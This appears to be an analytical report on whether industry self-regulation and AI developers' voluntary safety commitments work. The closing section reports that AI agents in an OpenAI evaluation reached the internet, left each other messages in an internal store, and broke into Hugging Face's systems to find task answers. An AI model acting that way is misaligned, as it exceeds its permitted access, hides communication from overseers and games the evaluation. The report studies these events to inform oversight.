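About six months after the final audits, the researchers also measured pollution at every plant and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new rules. Truthful reports could hurt a factory only because Gujarat's regulator could act on them. The dirtiest plants cut pollution most, which fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

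Duflo and her colleagues introduced all four changes together, so the experiment can't show which had the largest effect. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments had a separate effect. They also caution that the findings may not apply in other industries or countries. Still, Gujarat already had safeguards on paper, including a limit on how many years an auditor could serve the same plant and the threat that auditors could lose their licences. Neither had prevented false reports while factories chose and paid their auditors.

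### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Chemical companies tried to regulate themselves after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Polls showed that the American public blamed the whole industry, and between 1980 and 1990 the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to join. It has ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices, such as emergency planning and pollution prevention.

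The codes specified what companies should organise but set no targets for results. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. A member of the association's board described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled nobody for this when King and Lenox evaluated the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

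King and Lenox used the emissions reports that American plants must file with the government, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level predicted from its size and branch of the industry. Companies that polluted more than predicted were more likely to be members, which is consistent with some joining to improve their image.

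Members then cleaned up more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox found that non-members' yearly rate of reduction was about 11 percentage points higher after 1990 than before, while members' was less than two points higher. The post-1990 difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant when they compared each company only with itself, before and after joining or leaving. But few companies changed their membership, so that test had little data. None of the models showed that membership helped.

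King and Lenox mention other possible explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier at the start, or campaigners may have turned their attention to companies outside the programme. Emissions fell by nearly half across the industry, so members did improve.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger thought King and Lenox had not dealt properly with the companies' choice to join. The programme will look worse than it is if companies that find it hard to cut pollution are more likely to join, and better than it is if the companies that join were going to clean up anyway. The usual remedy is an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a company joins but has no other influence on the outcome. They used, among other things, the characteristics of a company's other plants. If local politics forces a company to clean up a plant in New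 Jersey, joining costs the company less because it must do some of the work anyway, but conditions at its plant in Louisiana haven't changed.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used this method to study 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Their earlier working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, used a smaller sample and mostly found no difference in pollution relative to plant size, though a few analyses showed increases of 7–9%. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither paper found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

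Membership did appear to reduce accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran examined 304 accidents that each killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 member plants, a 69% reduction. They suggest that the codes made senior managers pay attention to safety, because chief executives had to sign the reports and leading companies pressed the laggards at regional meetings. Preventing accidents also saves a company money on insurance and liability, while cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment and may earn nothing.

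That explanation is plausible, but the estimate behind it is fragile. Member plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. Membership appears to reduce accidents only after the statistical adjustment, and the result is significant only at the 10% level. A different adjustment, which matches member plants with similar non-members, gives a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the first estimate.

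The model's predictions also conflict. Without the programme, it predicts 4.31 accidents of all kinds per 100 member plants, but 6.70 accidents involving process safety or breaches of rules related to the codes. The second figure should not be higher than the first, because it counts only some of the same accidents, so the 69% deserves little weight. The study gives some reason to think that pressure between executives can reduce accidents, but almost no information about how much.

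All these results concern Responsible Care before 2005, when, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, it made independent certification compulsory for every participant.

### Peer review at nuclear power stations

American nuclear companies had a stronger reason to watch one another. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the companies feared that another accident anywhere would end the industry. Later that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company operating a nuclear plant joined.

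INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other companies, who know what good work looks like and where a plant might hide its problems. The team observes people at work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards, and discusses the weaknesses with management. INPO also grades the plant but doesn't publish the grades. It has shared them with the chief executives at a yearly meeting, where those with poor results face colleagues whose businesses depend on the industry's reputation. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

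This pressure sometimes worked only after the government stepped in. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO and executives from other companies then pressed the plant's owner to change its leadership, and its chief executive left the following year.

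The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the best-known study of INPO, considered it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox contrasted it with Responsible Care. INPO had fewer members, regulation limited the competition between them, and the NRC stood behind it as what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By 2000 INPO had twice disclosed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King similarly argued that successful self-regulation programmes have impartial checks and use campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members.

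Researchers cannot estimate the size of INPO's effect as they did for inspections, because the whole industry joined at about the same time, leaving no American plants outside it for comparison. Unplanned shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s, but INPO, the NRC's tighter rules after 1979 and companies' growing experience with their reactors could each have contributed. Rees's account shows that pressure between executives influenced particular decisions, but it does not show how many accidents INPO prevented.

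### Paying and protecting whistleblowers

An employee who reports wrongdoing takes most of the risk and usually gets little in return. The US Congress tried to change this for securities fraud with the Dodd–Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform. The federal securities regulator now pays a whistleblower 10–30% of the money it collects in a successful case with penalties above $1 million. The law also forbids employers to retaliate.

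Dodd–Frank applied to every listed company at once, which makes its effect on fraud hard to isolate. Researchers also can't observe all fraud, so if rewards lead employees to report more of it while companies commit less, the number of known cases might stay the same. Because the law introduced rewards and protection for whistleblowers together, comparing fraud before and after it wouldn't show whether either would have worked alone.

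A similar reward would be harder to apply at frontier developers, because whistleblowers are paid under Dodd–Frank from penalties for conduct that was already illegal. A researcher who thinks a company has tested a model too briefly may have no violation to report. How well any whistleblower rule for AI staff deters unsafe practice therefore depends partly on what other laws require.

### How much carries over to AI developers

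The best evidence here is for government interventions, partly because governments are well placed to run experiments. An agency can use a lottery to choose which sites to inspect, but nobody has randomly assigned chief executives to face their peers' disapproval at an annual meeting. These studies therefore don't show that inspections have more influence than peer pressure, which researchers have measured much less well.

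The same problem is worse at frontier developers because there are few of them. Suppose twelve companies each have 20 recorded safety incidents a year, and a regulator inspects six of them. If inspections reduce incidents by 9%, the inspected group should have about 109 incidents in a year and the uninspected group 120. But chance alone would often produce a gap of 15 or more. Researchers would need roughly 1,850 incidents in the uninspected group, or more than 15 years of data, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. These figures are invented, and detection would be harder in practice because the companies would also differ in other ways.

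A study would also need a trustworthy count of incidents. Injured workers have a financial reason to file a claim, which helps researchers see harm that an employer might not report. An incident inside a frontier developer may have no outside victim, and the number of known incidents depends on how closely the company monitors its models. Researchers could instead measure conduct, such as the days spent testing each model or the share of training runs monitored. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, because few have to report as much as American chemical companies do. Laws requiring developers to report testing and monitoring figures would make later interventions easier to evaluate, even if the reports changed nothing at first.

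Gujarat's checks worked because a second team could return to the same chimney and repeat the measurement. A second assessor could similarly retest an AI model if given the same version, with the same safeguards and enough computing power. But the result also depends on how hard the assessor tries to draw out a dangerous capability, so two honest teams may disagree by more than two pollution meters would. Researchers in Gujarat could also spot cheating because so many readings fell just below the legal limit. With only a handful of major AI models a year, a result just below a capability threshold could easily be innocent. The case for having someone other than the developer choose and pay the assessor doesn't depend on having that much data, since the conflict of interest is the same as in Gujarat.

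Publicity might work better or worse on AI developers than it did for OSHA. Large developers already attract constant press coverage, so one more critical announcement may add little. But Johnson's explanation for why publicity worked for OSHA was that employers feared how their workers would react, and large AI developers depend on researchers who are hard to replace and can leave for a rival.

INPO is an attractive model for AI because frontier developers are also few, and a serious accident at one could bring regulation on all of them. But AI developers compete far more directly than electricity companies with regional monopolies did. A chief executive who persuades a rival to delay a model may gain customers from the delay, so the rival has reason to distrust the advice. King and Lenox also point out that antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking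 a collective agreement. An industry body for AI would probably need a regulator to impose penalties, as the NRC did for INPO.

The OSHA study followed workplaces for up to five years after an inspection, and the Gujarat experiment ran for two. A frontier developer replaces its leading models several times in such a period, and the tests change with them, so developers might have stopped using a test by the time a careful study showed that it reduced harm. Findings about who pays an assessor, or whether a regulator can act on a bad report, should stay useful for longer because they don't depend on which model the assessor is testing.

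## Do AI developers keep the safety promises they make to governments?

Since 2023, AI companies have made several sets of voluntary public commitments to governments. No law enforces these commitments, and as with Responsible Care, a company that breaks one usually faces no penalty. Outsiders who want to check whether companies keep their commitments mostly rely on what the companies choose to publish.

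### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had made eight promises about their most powerful models. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The three-page text did not define what would count as keeping any of the promises.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks the eight promises using 30 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, with wording taken from the text of the promises. The three indicators for the promise to protect model weights, for example, are whether the company stores weights securely, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it.

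Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on all 30 indicators, using only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. The two scorers agreed on 76% of the 480 judgements, and the whole team discussed the rest until it reached a decision.

| Promise | Indicators | Average score |
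|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and tests | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information on risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Have people attack models to find flaws (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
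| Protect model weights | 3 | 23% |

Companies satisfied 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30, and Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed at least ten months after the others. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

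The top row of the table inflates the overall average. Half of the companies received full marks there because they made no models that produce sound or images, so they had nothing to label. Without that row, the average falls to about 47%.

Wang and colleagues report an average score for weight security of 17% in their summary, with 11 companies at zero, but 23% in their table, with ten at zero. The whole difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company, which has zero in the summary and 100% in the table. In both versions, most signatories had published no evidence of protecting weights as they had promised. The researchers acknowledge that some may have kept quiet for security reasons. But at least one company had published evidence for each of the three indicators, so some disclosure must be compatible with security.

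These scores measure what companies disclose rather than what they do, so a company's safety practice can be better or worse than its score suggests. On a yes-or-no indicator, a company gets the same point for a week of testing as for six months. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, yet Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published in July 2024, cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week.

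The vague wording made some promises easy to keep. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed developers for his project AI Lab Watch, told Transformer that Google, Microsoft and Meta rewarded outsiders for reporting some flaws but not jailbreaks, which are ways to get round a model's safeguards. He thought even a scheme with many such exclusions arguably kept the promise. He also criticised OpenAI for leaving problems with its models out of its scheme, but Wang's team gave OpenAI full marks. Either OpenAI changed the scheme later that year or the assessors applied different standards.

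Even if companies did everything they promised, that would not show that they did it because of the promises. The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, against 45% for those that signed in September. Wang's team suspects that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. OpenAI, for instance, had brought in outside experts to attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it signed. The team did not score the companies' practices from before they signed, so its results don't allow even a before-and-after comparison.

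Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, raises the same problem. Its six members scored 74% on average, and the other ten companies 41%. The forum may have helped its members, since it publishes technical reports on how to carry out such commitments. But they are also some of the largest developers, with more staff to run tests and write them up, so the gap probably overstates the effect of membership.

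### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies made further promises at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, a promise that is much easier to check.

METR's first comparison of such frameworks, in August 2024, covered three. In February 2025, several companies released theirs at about the same time. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written at the Paris summit, lists new frameworks from Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

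This is some of the better evidence that a promise to governments changed what AI developers did. Competition, or the European rules then in preparation, might eventually have led these five companies to publish a framework, but neither explains why they all did so around the agreed date. The promise seems at least to have made them publish sooner. In the five grades of evidence, a published framework counts as a written rule, one grade above a statement.

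Other signatories missed the deadline. According to METR, four more companies had joined the commitments by December 2025, and twelve companies in all had published a framework. Ten of them were among the original sixteen signatories, and the other two were Magic and Nvidia. Six original signatories were still missing from METR's list ten months after the deadline: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. A later count would be weaker evidence of whether companies keep the promise, because California's law has required large developers to publish a framework since January 2026.

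The published frameworks overlap most in the dangers they cover. Eleven of the twelve name biological or chemical weapons, but only six include AI that automates AI research. Seven describe how the company will try to bring out a model's full abilities during tests. Cohere's framework concentrates on harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs. A company could therefore keep its promise to publish a framework without addressing the dangers that most of the others prioritize.

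Anthropic used its right to revise its framework in February 2026, when it weakened its pledge to pause.

### Do outside ratings move companies?

Governments haven't penalised companies for breaking these promises, but researchers and campaigners can embarrass them by publishing scores. Wang's team modelled its method on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on 100 indicators of openness about how their models are made, what the models can do and how they are used. The index's average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025.

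Outside scoring probably explains part of the early rise. For the second edition, the Stanford researchers asked developers to report on themselves, and those reports contained information that the companies had not published before. It is hard to tell how much of the rise came from low first scores and how much from this request. The researchers had revised the indicators and rated a somewhat different group of companies before the later fall, so a harder test may explain some of it. Still, the series gives no evidence that being rated makes companies steadily more open.

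The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades developers from A to F. Between the editions of December 2024 and July 2025, OpenAI rose from D+ to C and Anthropic from C to C+, while the Chinese developer Zhipu fell from D to F. These changes could reflect what the companies did, what they disclosed or how the panel judged them, so the grades alone are not proof that any company acted because of an earlier grade.

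Stein-Perlman's criticisms were more specific, so it is easier to see how a company responded. He pointed out that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the 2023 commitments mention that ability. Meta told Transformer that it did not test specifically for this, but did assess autonomous cyber capabilities, which might appear before self-copying. Transformer reported no change in Meta's tests.

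Ratings may work mainly by helping other people put pressure on companies. Wang's team cites a study by Kogen (2024) of an older index from Ranking Digital Rights, which has scored technology and telecommunications companies since 2015. Kogen read the group's internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. She concluded that the index gave social movements clear, newsworthy information they could use in different ways. If AI ratings work like this, their effect depends on whether journalists, employees or legislators use them, much as the effect of OSHA's press releases depended on how employers expected their workers to react.

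Raters could measure their own influence better by choosing at random which gaps to raise with companies. Wang's team gave 224 zeros across the 16 companies. It could have picked half of those zeros at random, written to the companies about them and scored everything again a year later. If the zeros mentioned in the letters had turned into ones more often than the rest, the letters would be the likely reason. This would get around the small number of companies because it compares indicators. It would still measure only disclosure, and it could understate the letters' effect, because a company told about one gap might fix others too.

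### Two sets of promises from 2026

Wang's team recommended that future commitments be precise, tailored to each company and verifiable by the public. Two newer sets of promises can be judged by these criteria.

The first is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of its text. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

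1. It monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. The controls must also keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

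The signatories lead Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder and two Palantir executives attended the meeting but did not sign. All three companies had made the 2023 commitments.

On 3 December the White House announced dates for the companies' commitments. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026. They also agreed to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls these deadlines binding but notes that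 nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

The second set is the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III launched at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026. They came out of a meeting he held in Scotland in September and confidential talks led by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) lists all ten. One describes prudence at the frontier as common sense, and another states that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.

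Reports differ on whether companies signed the principles. LaCasse refers to signatories, but Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon helped draft the principles and that no company formally signed them.

| Test | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Some concrete tasks, some aims as loose as "protecting children" | Four named controls, later with dates, but no standard for an adequate audit | General values and limits |
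| Fit to the company | Nearly the same text for 16 companies, some of which trained few models | The same text for six companies | The same text for developers, chipmakers and businesses that use AI |
| Public verification | One promise of the eight is to report publicly | No duty to publish in any of the four layers | No reporting requirement |

The Accord does best on precision, because an observer can check whether a company had hired an auditor by 31 December. But a company could meet every date without testing any model for longer than before. The text doesn't specify what the auditor may see, whether it can repeat the company's tests, or how bad a finding has to be before training stops. Hiring an auditor would count as committing money or staff. To observe conduct, an outsider would have to learn what the auditor found and what the company did next.

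Each company also chooses its own auditor under the Accord, the same arrangement that led to false reports in Gujarat.

The Accord avoids the oddest mismatch in the 2023 commitments, which asked companies that hardly developed models to guard their model weights. It does so partly by covering fewer companies, which lowers the number of developers in the leverage formula. The companies it leaves out include Microsoft and Amazon, which have their own safety frameworks.

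Since 2023, it has become harder for the public to check whether developers keep their promises. The Accord's auditors and internal teams report to the board, so outsiders will learn only what the company decides to tell them. A separate federal scheme allows developers to let the government test models before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (September 2026) reported that neither side has to release the results or disclose whether a company took part.

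The Dumfries House Principles do worse on all three tests, though they cover some questions that the Accord omits. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes the line "developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The principles also call for international agreement on red lines for biological weapons and AI that copies itself. In IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), Ditchley's director describes them as a framework to guide choices, and the stated aim was not to design a regulatory system. By the standards of evidence used for the other promises, agreement to the principles counts only as a statement.

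### Do promises prepare the way for law or delay it?

Few defenders of voluntary promises want them to be permanent. Wildeford argues that good rules are hard to write in advance, so legislators should first watch companies try different practices. He points out that airlines adopted safety standards through their own associations, and these later became the basis for federal regulation. Safety frameworks have followed a similar path. One company piloted the idea in 2023, sixteen promised to adopt it in 2024, and California later wrote it into law.

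A promise can also gain some legal force without a statute. In a negligence suit, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care, often by looking at what similar companies do. Once most developers test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, one that skips the tests is easier to sue. But the same reasoning can protect weak practice, because if every developer tests for a week, a company that does so can point out that it followed custom.

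Wildeford also gives reasons for doubt. A company can withdraw a promise when it becomes inconvenient. Google said in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, but removed that commitment in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Developers are also in a prisoner's dilemma: they would all be better off if everyone were careful, but each gains by cutting corners while the others are careful. Aviation had decades to turn custom into law, whereas AI models change within months. He concludes that promises are a useful first step but binding rules will probably have to follow.

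Critics also worry that a promise can take the place of a law. When the White House announced the 2023 commitments, Ee and O'Brien asked in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* whether the commitments would become a basis for regulation or an obstacle to it. The companies had said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. More than three years later, the administration was still relying on voluntary promises.

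The Accord came as pressure for regulation was growing. The law firm Crowell & Moring observed in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that the White House had responded by endorsing what the president called self-policing. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, Trump ruled out federal regulation of AI even though some industry leaders had recently asked for it. The Accord does allow that, over time, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

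This sequence fits the claim that promises delay law, but Trump's opposition to regulation, which predates the Accord, explains it just as well. CBS News reported that he had earlier called off the signing of an order on voluntary model testing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation. His reluctance could have produced both the Accord and the absence of a federal law. Showing that the Accord itself caused a delay would require finding legislators who had been ready to back a bill and changed their minds because the companies had signed. Such a reaction is plausible, given the experiments in which a green nudge reduced support for a carbon tax.

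The argument that promises are trial runs also depends on somebody seeing the results. Regulators could learn from airlines' safety practices because crashes were public and investigators published their causes. If the Accord's auditors report only to company boards, legislators will be able to find out in 2027 whether six companies hired auditors, but not what the auditors found or whether the companies fixed any problems.

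## Do a developer's own safety rules hold when they become costly?

Under the White House Accord, each company still writes and runs its own controls. These cost little until a model reaches a threshold, when the company may have to hold back a product while its rivals keep selling theirs. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI approached that point. Anthropic rewrote its rule before the most expensive part applied. OpenAI slowed down a model that was nearing a threshold, but an accident had already forced it to stop other work.

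### Why competition weakens internal rules

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of teams racing to create the first powerful AI. Precautions slow a team down, so each team decides how much safety to trade for speed. The model makes these assumptions:

- Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
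- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.
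- The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

In an invented example, company A has a capability of 0.9, company B has 0.7, enmity is 0.5, and both companies know these figures. If A takes every precaution, its score is −0.1, and B can win by setting its safety just below 0.8. B then expects a payoff of almost 0.8, compared with 0.5 if it lets A win. So B cuts its precautions, and A has to cut its own to stay ahead.

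The cutting stops when B no longer gains from it. Write Δ for A's lead, which is 0.2 here. If A's safety level is s, B expects (1 − e)s from letting A win and about s − Δ from beating it. B stops competing on safety when

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The most safety A can afford is therefore 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. It builds its AI first, with a 60% chance of disaster.

A's expected payoff is then 0.4 and B's is 0.2. If both had taken full precautions, A would still have won, and the expected payoffs would have been 1 for A and 0.5 for B. Both companies prefer that outcome, but A can't bring it about by being careful on its own, because B could do better still by cutting its precautions while A keeps to them.

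| A's lead | Enmity | Safety A can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0% |

Suppose A has an internal rule that requires a safety level of 0.8. A can follow the rule and still win if its lead is 0.4, but if its lead is only 0.2, following the rule means losing to a company that takes fewer precautions. A could therefore keep the rule one year and drop it the next because its lead shrank, even if its executives care about safety as much as before.

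Knowing more about rivals can also make the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues averaged over leads of different sizes by assuming that each team's capability falls at random between 0 and some maximum. With two teams, a maximum of 2 and enmity of 1, their formulas give no risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if every team knows all the capabilities, because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. With five teams that know all the capabilities, the risk is 67%.

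The more recent *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives a reason to want openness. It summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Both results can be right, because secrecy may ease the pressure on companies that are racing anyway, while companies that want to show restraint need to see that their rivals are doing the same.

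Armstrong and his co-authors left a lot out of their model, and they acknowledged some of the omissions. In the model, every team has the same enmity towards every other, and everyone knows exactly how much a precaution reduces the risk. It has no customers, courts or regulators. There is only one race, and only the winner can cause a disaster.

A careless company can hurt itself long before anyone wins the race. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds, in which a team that ignores safety moves faster and saves money but risks a setback that erases its gains. When that risk is large enough, even a selfish team can do better by being cautious.

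Some evidence suggests that people behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. A simplified game is weak evidence about what executives would do with billions of dollars at stake, but it suggests that a company's willingness to keep a safety rule may depend on its position in the race as well as its attitude to risk.

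### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises the main commitment as pausing development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of dangerous capability.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), if the company determined that a model needed a higher security standard and could not meet it at once, it would use temporary measures that gave the same assurance and monitor the models still in training. If one of those became as capable as the model that needed the protection, Anthropic would "pause training until" it had implemented the standard and shown that it was sufficient.

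A footnote in that policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The reason was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered its requirements, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and argue to the US government for regulation.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Whether Anthropic must delay now depends on what competitors are doing.

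| Situation | 2025 policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Pause training if the required security is missing | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All competitors at that level have strong safeguards | Same | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards match or exceed theirs |
| The race is close and a competitor has weak safeguards | Same, but Anthropic may lower the requirement after admitting the risk | No commitment to delay |

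A model counts as "highly capable" if, for example, it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The race model predicts the most pressure to cut precautions in the situation described in the last row. Version 3.0 keeps the duty to delay for cases where Anthropic has a comfortable lead or careful rivals, and so would lose least by delaying.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate. But a company has that freedom without a policy, and outsiders cannot hold it to a pause that it has only reserved the right to make.

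One of the three main reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the change was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

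The second reason was political: Anthropic had hoped governments would act as the evidence of danger grew, but federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, the company doubted anyone could meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that described the strongest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

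All three stemmed from the worry in the race model that if a careful company stops and others don't, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had "not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that the company had also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

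Critics replied that a promise to stop is only useful if it holds under this pressure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that safety commitments from any AI developer are worthless. A critic in the online discussion *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* thought Anthropic had presented the older policy misleadingly, since it did not strictly require a pause and the company was unlikely to make one.

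The older wording supports part of each complaint. It contained an unambiguous promise to pause training in one situation, but it also allowed temporary measures, an exemption and revision by the board. Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy, so "broke" may be too strong a word. The practical result for anyone who had relied on the promise is still much the same as if Anthropic had broken it.

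Anthropic had already followed the rule once, when doing so cost less. In May 2025 it introduced the stronger protections that its policy required for models that might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, including classifiers that block dangerous content. The company credits the policy with spurring this work and reports that the costs were reasonable. By its own account, then, a written rule changed both its spending and its conduct.

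The next thresholds would have been more burdensome, and Anthropic's models were getting close to them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but acknowledged that this was becoming difficult to rule out. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. The timing fits the view that Anthropic changed the rule because it was about to become burdensome. It also fits Anthropic's explanation that the thresholds were too vague to use, since a vague threshold only causes trouble when a model gets near it.

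### The attack on Hugging Face and the pauses that followed

The pressure on OpenAI's rules that summer began with a safety test. The company was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which AI agents try to exploit flaws in software, to find out what its models could do and which safeguards they would need. It had turned off many of the protections that apply to the models its customers use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident that followed.

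Some agents in earlier training runs had found a way onto the internet and were leaving each other messages in an internal software store. One OpenAI team noticed signs of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the store, and the security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt it. The people leading the response didn't know about the messages or understand their significance, and the evaluations resumed.

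By 8 July the agents had created another board. Many were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Starting on 11 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR found roughly 700 agents took part and about 1,200 exchanged messages.

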